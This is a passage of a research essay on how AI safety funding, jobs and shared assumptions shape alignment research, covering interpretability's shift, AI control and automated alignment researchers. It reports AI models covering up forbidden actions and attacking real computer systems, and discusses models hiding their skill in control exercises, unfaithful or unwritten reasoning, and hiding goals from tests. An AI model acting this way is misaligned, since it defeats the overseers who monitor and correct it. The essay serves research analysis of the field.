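The comparison with Anthropic has limits. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that donations from legitimately earned employee equity would not be clawed back, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. So a crash would threaten future grants but probably not past ones. Organisations that had hired staff expecting those future grants would still be in trouble.

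### Counting alignment researchers

Jobs look far less concentrated than money, at least on one detailed count from September 2025. It lists 68 active organisations with about 620 full-time staff in technical AI safety. The compiler visited each organisation's website and estimated its headcount. The largest employer is UK AISI, a government body, with 50 people. The testing nonprofit METR has 31. Four companies together have 90, or 15% of the total: Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5.

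The list includes the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Keeping only the larger entry gives a sum of squared shares of 0.033, the same as about 30 employers of equal size would give. On these figures, jobs in the field are spread at least ten times as widely as philanthropic money.

But the lab figures are probably too low. When readers were surprised by how small they were, the compiler replied that they cover only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and agreed that they might be underestimates. Someone who spends two days a week on safety and three on making a model better at coding is not counted. The count outside the labs may also be too low. An academic in the field objected that it misses Chinese institutes and many university researchers who do safety work without calling it that. Since both counts may be too low, the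 labs' share could be overstated or understated.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. Olson was criticizing how little AI companies invest in safety, but that number is still several times the 90 on the earlier list.

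The largest disagreement is about post-training, the stage at which developers take a model that has learned from a huge body of text and train it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. Training on feedback, one of the main alignment methods, happens at this stage, and so does much of the work that makes a model worth paying for. If alignment research means making AI systems do what people intend, it includes the work of a researcher who finds a better way to stop a model from flattering its users. Someone who reserves the term for work on much more capable future systems might not count that researcher. The table shows how much this could matter. Only the first row is an actual count, and the others change one assumption at a time.

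| Who counts | At the labs | Elsewhere | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The September 2025 list | 90 | 530 | 15% |
| 300 safety staff at the labs, in line with Parmy Olson's comparison | 300 | 530 | 36% |
| The list, plus 500 post-training staff | 590 | 530 | 53% |
| The same, plus 500 uncounted academics | 590 | 1,030 | 36% |

If those 500 post-training staff were split evenly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the field would have the equivalent of about 10 equal employers instead of 30. Small changes in the definition of a safety researcher can have a large effect because the labs are now so big. Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in November 2026, according to Pollard. Counting another 2% of them as safety researchers would add 106 people, more than the list has for all four companies combined.

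The number of employers also makes jobs outside the labs look more independent than they are. Many of the nonprofits on the list get most of their budget from the same foundation. A researcher who moves between them gets a new manager and perhaps a new research agenda, but Moskovitz and Tuna may well still fund most of the salary.

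## How funders and employers influence what researchers work on

A foundation that pays most of a researcher's salary does not necessarily decide what the researcher studies. The second premise holds only if funding and jobs change what people choose to work on or who gets to do the research, either of which can happen without a funder or employer giving instructions.

### Hiring people who already agree

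An employer that recruits only people who share its views will have a uniform staff even if nobody changes their mind after joining. Anthropic seems to have begun this way. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay on the effective altruism forum, Daniela and Dario Amodei described the company in 2022 as a "focused research bet" by a tightly aligned group that had left OpenAI. The essay suggests that employees' idea of what safety means may narrow after they join, because their colleagues and friends all share the company's view. A commenter replied that the selection of people who join Anthropic arguably has a bigger effect, and the essayist agreed.

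Dario Amodei's history fits the commenter's view. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about the risk from superintelligence between Amodei, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander set out to show that employers did not create the worry about AI risk, and this is good evidence for that claim. It is much weaker evidence about research methods, since people who share the worry can still disagree about what to do.

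If a lab hires people who already share its views, an outsider who learns that forty of its safety researchers favour the same method has little more evidence for that method than if only the person who hired them favoured it. Hiring this way narrows the range of research across the field only if the large employers select for similar views, or if the people they turn away cannot find work elsewhere.

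### Proposals that are hard to judge

A funder can narrow research without preferring any agenda, simply because some proposals are easier to judge than others. Suppose that a funder receives equal numbers of proposals on familiar and unfamiliar topics, and that 20% of each are worth funding. A reviewer's verdict is right 90% of the time on familiar topics but only 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Among the proposals that the reviewer likes, the share worth funding is

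- familiar topics: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%
- unfamiliar topics: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%.

A funder that wants each project to have at least an even chance of being good will fund only familiar topics, even though there are just as many good proposals on unfamiliar ones. More reviewers would help, because an unfamiliar proposal's chance of being good would rise to 46% if three people independently liked it, and to 56% if a fourth agreed.

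These numbers are invented, but reviewers really are scarce. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 came to nearly $50 million for each of the team's three investigators. With so few reviewers, one person's blind spot can affect a large part of the field.

### The dispute over ambitious research

In May 2026, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research, meaning attempts to solve fundamental problems that would greatly improve our ability to control AI. Braun's examples included agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and some interpretability. Proposals for such research are hard for grantmakers to assess because they often lack short-term milestones and may come from people with no obvious track record. Braun thought this was probably true of any research field and did not claim that grantmakers could easily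 fix it.

One participant in the discussion guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate such proposals, and that these people often have strong opinions and prefer other research directions. But Braun said that leading interpretability researchers get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle. If so, funders have more expertise available than they use.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed with Braun about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies that end up pushing people towards whatever problems are currently important. He mostly disagreed about grants, and he doubted that the field needed more ambition. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, had tried its approach. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, had probably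 been quite bad for AI safety overall. He thought its researchers could have done something more useful and that its air of ambition made the work worse.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving then said that the organisation had made about $40 million of grants over the previous year to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. This was before the $160 million for Resolution. The grantmaker counted only people who were trying to reduce the risk of misalignment and knew the field's literature well. They did not think the figure settled whether funders discourage ambition, and said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more. But the grants do rule out the extreme version of the complaint, that nobody will fund such work.

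The number of people working on mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind about it. This growth is also hard to reconcile with the idea that incentives simply punish ambition. If Shlegeris is right, too many people joined this one ambitious agenda, which can also reduce a field's variety.

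### Access, pay and careers

Researchers can only experiment on systems they can access. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that only AI companies have, including records of how people use deployed models, internal reports of safety failures and fine-tuning data. Academics who work with a company usually get limited access and often need its approval to publish. An outside researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot misleads its users may therefore have to study something else.

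Lack of access to large models and computing power affects some agendas more than others. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, so the topic suits universities. Agent foundations needs hardly any computing power, so lack of access cannot explain why few people work on it.

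Pay could influence what researchers work on. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety work at a lab. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a forum post from October 2024, claims that many training programmes use preparing people for well-paid, prestigious jobs as a flawed stand-in for reducing risk. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much pay and prestige matter to researchers, who may not know themselves.

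In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey describes applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier company, and not expecting the money to have much influence. As a precaution, Bailey promised several close friends or relatives that, if hired there, Bailey would donate everything the job paid above a less lucrative alternative. The job almost immediately became much less appealing. The promise had changed the pay but not the work, so the money was probably the reason. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but others could easily repeat the exercise.

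The best survey evidence on institutional pressure is about a different choice, between technical methods and studies that collect data from people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Survey respondents rated, from 0 to 4, how much various obstacles had affected their ability to do research with people.

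| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Cost was a bigger obstacle than career concerns, which most respondents did not see as the main problem. One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a planned $300,000 study, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000. Advisers were a third obstacle, mentioned mainly in the interviews, where junior researchers described some who opposed work with human subjects or saw no value in it. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in such research than most, so advisers may be less of an obstacle elsewhere. But the difference in cost would push people towards technical methods even if every adviser were neutral.

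### Applicants who guess what a funder wants

A doctoral student interviewed by Bo and colleagues had an adviser who cared mostly about benchmark scores. The student planned to work on topics that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Grant applicants can also present their work to suit funders. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a warning that online groups had sprung up to game grant applications around 2022, when effective altruist funders suddenly had a lot of money. The warning was hearsay and was not specifically about alignment.

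Applicants who guess what a funder wants may change their project to fit, which makes research narrower, or change only its description, which makes research look narrower while leaving it as varied as before. These two effects are hard to tell apart when the variety of research is measured by classifying titles and abstracts.

### Evaluators with ties to the labs

A researcher whose job is to check a company's models may hesitate to publish a finding that would hurt the people who pay for the work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the funding and staffing ties of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, these charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely between all three. He suggests judging the evaluators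 by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

Bak-Coleman maps connections but does not claim that any of them changed a result. Some could even make an evaluator stricter. One of his examples is Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Alexander retells a *New Yorker* story in which Hedley urged OpenAI's leaders to join with other labs to avoid an arms race, and the company's president kept asking how it could raise more money and win. That experience might make Hedley a harsh judge of OpenAI.

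Donations are a more direct tie, and organisations handle them differently. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it is usually stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. Such policies will matter more as Anthropic's staff become able to sell their shares. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's new safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's staff could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review it.

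*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* is about this prospect. Its argument is that an organisation that depends on Anthropic wealth gradually loses the capacity to conclude that somebody should restrain Anthropic, even if everyone involved is honest and the company is behaving well. Donors need not coordinate, because people with the same employer, friends and financial interests will tend to like the same charities. The essay makes three predictions for the following five years:

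- Money from Anthropic shares becomes more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the average.
- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

The essayist would concede the argument if more than half of all the money came from outside industry and organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

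The first prediction could easily come true. It would require about $1.2 billion a year on top of the $1.8 billion forecast for all funders in 2026. But its coming true would show only that Anthropic's shareholders could influence research. Slow growth among groups that want binding limits would be better evidence of actual influence, though it could also mean that donors think those groups are mistaken. METR might grow slowly because it turns down money, which would mean its safeguard was working.

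The essay also lists forces that could prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations with no roots in effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund it. Funders may have conflict-of-interest rules that the essayist did not know about. Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, and some may donate to its critics.

### What researchers publish

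If employers influence research, what they publish should differ from what others publish. Delaney and colleagues looked at 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released between January 2022 and July 2024. For each research approach, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Approach | Papers | Expected change in the labs' effort |
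|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Little reason to fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Little reason to fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Little reason to fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Little reason to fall |
| Honesty, power-seeking, removing dangerous knowledge, and control of untrusted AI | 8 | Some increase |
| Safety by design, model organisms and multi-agent safety | 3 | Little reason to rise |

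The top and bottom of the table are what you would expect from commercial incentives. Training on human feedback makes chatbots much more helpful. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations and formal proofs of safety, would probably not improve a company's products for years. Multi-agent safety deals with harm from interactions between AI systems, where it may be unclear which company is to blame.

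Incentives explain the rest of the pattern less well. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues thought might reflect the company's values and history. Anthropic researchers also pioneered model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. They did this even though companies have reason to avoid such work, since it may attract regulation and lawsuits. The count of papers also leaves out unpublished research and some of DeepMind's work on multi-agent systems. Other funders can fill gaps that labs leave, as a British government agency did when it put £59 million into AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

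A larger and newer count by Strauss and colleagues covers 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and 795 from six American universities, up to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while only the universities still paid attention to ethics and bias. This difference is hard to explain by evidence alone, since both groups could read the same studies. But the universities did little to fill most of the other gaps. Only 6% of their papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation or the use of AI in medicine and finance, compared with 4% at the companies.

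*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which is mainly about how safety research neglects racism, shows the same shift. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the total number of safety papers rose from about 34 to about 1,300, while the number on agent foundations only went from about six to about eight. These figures give no sign that existing researchers left for other topics, though much of the work on agent foundations appears on forums and never reaches a conference. It is therefore more useful to ask why nearly all the newcomers chose other topics. Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which fits the preference for cheap and quick methods in Bo and colleagues' interviews.

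For AI research in general, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, compared papers with and without company authors. They used a statistical model to sort preprints by topic, drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, and measured how evenly the papers were spread over topics and how different the topics were. Company research was less diverse on every measure.

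The result was much weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published. Companies were significantly less diverse, at the 5% level, in only two of the nine basic comparisons. The least diverse organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although these estimates were imprecise. University jobs may therefore do less to keep research diverse than one would hope, at least at the universities that produce the most AI research.

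### Conformity or evidence

Researchers may also have settled on similar methods because the others did not work. MIRI, long the main center for agent foundations research, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI had built its reputation on this research and had no products to improve, so commercial pressure probably does not explain the move.

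The interpretability team at Google DeepMind also changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and now works on whatever seems most useful in preparing for AGI. The team believes this has already proved more promising. Nanda likewise told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead. The team worked at DeepMind under both approaches, so a change of employer cannot explain the shift. But practical methods are also more useful to a company, so both evidence and incentives favored the change.

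Researchers might also converge on the same agendas without good evidence or pressure from funders. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, argues that most researchers choose problems on which they can make progress, whether or not those are the problems that must be solved to avert disaster. Researchers would then sincerely report that their agenda was working and the alternatives were not, and they could all be right while neglecting the most important problem. More funders would not fix this if they also judged agendas by visible progress.

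Distinguishing conformity from a response to evidence requires cases where funding changed but the evidence did not. Good Ventures' decision to stop funding some categories of work may be one. If researchers in those categories soon moved to topics it still supported, without any new result to explain the move, money was probably the cause. If they looked for other funders and carried on, they were probably following their own judgement. A funder could get cleaner evidence by choosing at random among proposals close to its cut-off and checking several years later what the funded and rejected applicants were working on. If the rejected applicants had switched to more fashionable topics and the funded ones had not, that would suggest conformity.

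Another useful comparison would be between people who have seen the same evidence but depend on funders to different degrees. Tenured professors and researchers with private means can pursue an unpopular agenda with less risk to their income. Conformity is probably important if their agendas are much more varied than those of lab employees and grantees, and probably not very important if the spread is similar. Labs may also have avoided hiring people with unusual views, which would produce the same difference, so the comparison should follow the same people as they join and leave the labs.

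## What the main research agendas assume in common

The danger to the field depends on what the main research agendas assume, whether researchers settled on similar agendas because of evidence or because of salaries. The third premise is that the agendas with the most money and people share assumptions, and the fourth is that they fail together if a shared assumption is false. The evidence supports the third premise well, but it supports only a weaker form of the fourth.

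### Where the effort goes

Arb Research's annual review roughly estimates the number of full-time staff for most of the agendas it covers. The table shows some of the largest agendas, two newer ones and the total for theory.

| Agenda | Estimated staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting models towards better outputs, including training on feedback | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering the mechanisms inside models | 100–200 |
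| Safeguards: filters and monitors around a deployed model | More than 100 |
| AI-generated training data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding: splitting a model's internal activity into separate features | 50–100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| AI control: getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Eight theory agendas together | 14–73 |

Even at the top of its range, theory has about a seventh as many people as iterative alignment. The theory total leaves out agent foundations, for which Arb Research gives no estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the earlier count of 620 technical staff, lists ten people working on agent foundations at MIRI before that work ended in 2024, so including agent foundations would probably not change the ratio much.

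These numbers are reliable only for showing large differences. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and one person can appear in several. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, for example, list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. According to its *Methodology* page, the review uses only public information and mostly captures work that someone could already write a paper about. It may therefore undercount both early theoretical work and unpublished work at the labs.

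Not all of the 500 people in iterative alignment are deliberately betting on it. The same page describes the agenda as leaderless, and many of them would be improving chatbots even if nobody worried about more capable systems.

Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they tend to behave, are another large area. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers on testing capabilities and 13 on testing how well models work autonomously, while agent foundations has ten outputs in total. Philanthropic funding was once even more concentrated on evaluations. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024) found that evaluations and benchmarks accounted for 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made so far that year. All other technical safety work was on course to receive about $11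 million over the full year, down from $62 million in 2022.

The analyst sorted most grants by name alone and expected some errors. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so the 68% may reflect that call more than a settled preference. A later call in February 2025 offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, including interpretability, control and some theory. Total technical grants more than tripled in 2025, and Coefficient Giving has since put large sums into mathematical work. The 68% is therefore a poor guide to what Coefficient Giving supports now.

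Training programmes also affect which areas people work in. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* credits graduates of the mentorship programmes it funds with contributions to areas such as interpretability, evaluations and loss of control. One of these programmes, MATS, trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, which is more than the highest estimate for all eight theory agendas combined. Changing the topics its mentors offer could therefore noticeably change the field.

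### Five assumptions and who needs them

Arb Research's account of the reasoning behind iterative alignment consists almost entirely of assumptions. Language models might develop into AGI, progress is smooth, training does not create a hidden optimiser with its own goals, and a model that has never practised deception will be bad at it. This is the reviewers' reconstruction, and people who do the work might put it differently. But several of its items also matter to other agendas. Five assumptions seem especially widespread:

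1. Resemblance: dangerous systems will be similar enough to today's language models for methods and findings to carry over.
2. Visibility: bad behaviour will show up in tests, or in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
3. Time: developers will be able to learn from failures before one of them is catastrophic.
4. AI labour: AI systems can do much of the alignment research.
5. Adoption: labs will use methods that work, even if they are costly.

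In the table below, "yes" means an agenda would lose most of its value for very capable systems if the assumption were false, and "partly" means it would lose some of it. The entries are judgements, and people who work on these agendas would dispute some of them.

| Agenda | Resemblance | Visibility | Time | AI labour | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Already met |
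| Evaluations | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| AI control | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly met |
| Debate | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Agent foundations | No | No | No | No | Yes |

#### Resemblance

Monitoring written reasoning most obviously depends on this assumption, because it is useless on a system that does not reason in words. Training on feedback could work on any system that learns from ratings, but its successes so far are with models that had already absorbed human concepts from large amounts of text. A system without those concepts might learn something different from the same ratings.

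Interpretability needs a neural network but not necessarily a language model, and some of its best-known findings come from image models. A bigger change in how AI is built could still make its methods less useful. High-actuation spaces, a small theory agenda in Arb Research's list, starts from the worry that current tools would not transfer to AI built on very different hardware.

Evaluators can write new tests for a new kind of system, but their earlier results would be much less informative. Control requires a system whose actions a weaker, trusted model can inspect, and debate requires one that can argue in language. Both could still work on a new design that kept those features. Agent foundations is the exception because it aims to define alignment for any agent, regardless of design.

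#### Visibility

Evaluations, training on feedback and monitoring written reasoning all need bad behaviour to be visible. An evaluation is only informative if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and raters can only penalise what they notice. Arb Research says that monitoring written reasoning relies on the reasoning staying faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Control, like monitoring, involves watching a model for signs of misbehaviour, but its researchers suppose that the model is already trying to subvert their safety measures and ask whether they can still prevent serious damage. They need to know how good the model's attacks could be, though they don't need it to reveal its intentions in a test. They usually estimate this by having models play the attacker, and the estimate will be too low if a model hides its skill in these exercises.

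Interpretability depends more than it seems to on misbehaviour being visible. Researchers hope to catch a model that lies convincingly by looking inside it, but to check that a lie detector works, they need examples in which they already know the model is lying. Arb Research records the criticism that strategic deception is hard to tell from a low-level reflex. A detector developed on obvious lies might also miss the convincing ones it is meant to catch. Debate has a milder version of the problem, because the opposing debater has to find the flaw and make a judge see it. Researchers can develop a theory of agents without observing any misbehaviour.

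#### Time

Training on feedback improves through repeated correction, so it works only if early mistakes are survivable. Evaluations are useful only if someone has time to respond between a worrying result and actual harm. Interpretability researchers increasingly measure their progress on current models, so they need several more generations of models to find out what works.

Monitoring and control are less dependent on time because they can block a dangerous action immediately, but they still work best if the gap between the monitor and the model it watches grows slowly. Mathematical work on debate aims at guarantees that would hold before any failure, but testing whether human judges follow the arguments requires experiments.

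The "no" for agent foundations needs a qualification. The agenda is meant for a situation in which the first serious failure is also the last, so it does not depend on learning from failures. But it is slow, which is partly why MIRI left it. Agent foundations and training on feedback can therefore both fail if very capable systems arrive soon, which correlates two agendas that otherwise have little in common. According to Arb Research, leaders at three major AI companies had given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for the full automation of AI research.

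#### AI labour

Control depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems can do good alignment research. Keeping an untrusted model from doing harm is worthwhile mainly if the model can do valuable work in the meantime, and the most valuable work would be figuring out how to align its successors. If AI systems turn out to be bad at that research, control only delays the problem.

Training on feedback already uses AI raters and will need them more as tasks get harder for people to judge. Interpretability could continue without AI systems that do research, but a model has far too many components for people to examine by hand. Debate is partly a way to supervise such systems, so it loses one of its main uses if they cannot do research. People can write evaluations, read a model's reasoning and prove theorems about agents without AI help, though AI would speed up all three.

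#### Adoption

Labs already train models on feedback because it makes their products better. They also fund interpretability and use some of it, which is why the table lists "partly met". The other agendas need labs to accept drawbacks. Control can require delays and human review, and monitoring written reasoning requires developers to avoid training methods that would teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Debate would require labs to change how they train models.

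Evaluations need someone to act on a bad result. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* raises the concern that heavy spending on evaluations will teach us a lot about when frightening systems emerge but won't stop anyone from building them or prompt any response. Agent foundations avoids the first four assumptions but probably depends on the fifth more than any other agenda does, since its results might call for a completely different design.

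There are reasons to doubt that labs will accept large costs. Safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies that Arb Research compared. In an essay listed in the same review, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that companies are unlikely to make rigorous safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) if very capable AI arrives soon. More varied research would not solve this problem. A funder worried about adoption might do better to support work on regulation, or on methods cheap enough that labs would want them anyway.

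### Would the agendas fail together?

The table supports the third premise. The agenda with by far the most staff depends on the first three assumptions, and every other agenda except agent foundations depends on each of them at least partly. These assumptions are also related, so treating them as separate risks would make the field look safer than it is. If a new kind of system learned much faster than today's models and reasoned without words, the assumptions of resemblance and visibility would both fail, and developers would have less time to learn from mistakes.

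The case for alternatives is weaker for the fourth premise, resemblance, than for visibility, because so many of the entries for resemblance are "partly". In the probability model described earlier, an agenda from outside the group lost most of its advantage when the others kept even a 3% chance of success without their shared assumption. Control and debate might well keep that much of a chance if future systems differ from today's. Evaluations and training on feedback seem less likely to do so if visibility fails completely.

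The main agendas probably share more than these five assumptions. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) points out that most alignment research is about making one very capable system pursue human-compatible goals. The danger might instead come from interactions among many systems that are each acceptable alone. Arb Research lists agendas on this problem too, but estimates that only about 10 people work on the theory of aligning multiple AI systems and 10 to 15 on the tools.

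There is another gap in Arb Research's guesses about which classic problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. It guessed that many agendas would help with the risk that a system could fool its supervisors. But apart from evaluations, it listed only theory and multi-agent agendas as helping with the problem that capable systems may naturally resist correction. If that problem turns out to be serious, very few people will have worked on it directly.

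### What happened to ambitious interpretability

Interpretability is the clearest example of researchers revising a large bet. For several years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain neural networks completely. One obstacle was that a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one well-known case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

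The usual tool for untangling a network's internal activity is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites that activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arb Research found 44 outputs on sparse coding in a year and described the funders of this work as "everyone, roughly". Frontier labs, Coefficient Giving and smaller funds had all paid for work that depended on the same explanation of the same obstacle, so having several funders did little to diversify the bet.

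In 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and reduced its work on them. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced a wider turn to practical work. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and measures progress on test tasks with clear answers. It has also urged others who share its goals, in universities and companies, to do the same.

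Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team is in a hurry partly because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor from the outside.

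The trouble with written reasoning is direct evidence against the assumption about visibility, and interpretability is one of the few agendas that could compensate. The assumption about time has held up better. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude, Anthropic's model, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions it was not allowed to take. None of them was a catastrophe, and the team has worked hard to find out why they happened. Learning from failures is supposed to work this way, but surviving the early ones does not guarantee that a later one will be survivable.

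The two moves probably increase correlation across the field. Both teams now do more work that they can check against current models, so more of their work depends on future models being similar to current ones. DeepMind's researchers argued only that more people should take the practical approach "on the margin", meaning given how many were doing so at the time. That was reasonable in late 2025. Arb Research estimated that 100 to 200 people worked on reverse engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on practical interpretability. Now that Anthropic's team has moved too, another researcher adds less by switching.

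Some researchers think the retreat is premature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is still finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out a computation. It adds that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a more radical challenge in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. The image model that convinced many of them had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. On this account, flaws in an old model and weak tools caused most of the confusion, and researchers could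 have studied networks directly all along.

The essay is informal, Cammarata calls its thesis a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability being feasible. If the thesis is right, much of a field accepted one explanation, superposition, built its main tool around it, and then partly gave up on the larger goal when the tool worked less well than hoped. The people who accepted superposition, including Cammarata, had good reasons. Paying a few researchers to keep studying individual neurons in newer models might have revealed the problem years earlier.

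### AI systems as alignment researchers

The assumption about AI labour deserves more attention than the others because labs are already acting on it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

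This is strong evidence that AI can do one important type of alignment research. All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. Problems without a reliable measure are harder to automate. For example, a model that hides its goals from every available test would get a good score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is mainly about the mistakes that could go unnoticed in work on such problems.

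The ability to choose which research to do is also difficult to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. The model's lead over random guessing may be partly luck, since guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time, and this was the best result from several models.

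When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that models are getting worse, but there is no sign that general progress is improving this skill. If most experts share a mistaken assumption, a model that rejects it will lose marks for being right. Scores near chance are still discouraging, because a model with good judgement and unusual opinions should agree with experts on clearly weak proposals.

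These results suggest that automation will help some agendas much more than others. Suppose half of a field's output is on problems with clear measures and half is on problems without them. If AI multiplies output on the first kind by ten and on the second by two, the second kind's share falls from 50% to 17%, even if funders' priorities stay the same. Drawing on Messeri and Crockett, Singer and Garzino Demo describe a similar concern that scientists who rely on AI may come to prefer the questions it handles well and wrongly believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis.

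Proving theorems about agents could speed up as much as experiments do, because a computer can check a formal proof. But agent foundations consists largely of choosing definitions that capture what we care about, and those choices are harder to check.

### Do AI researchers make the same mistakes?

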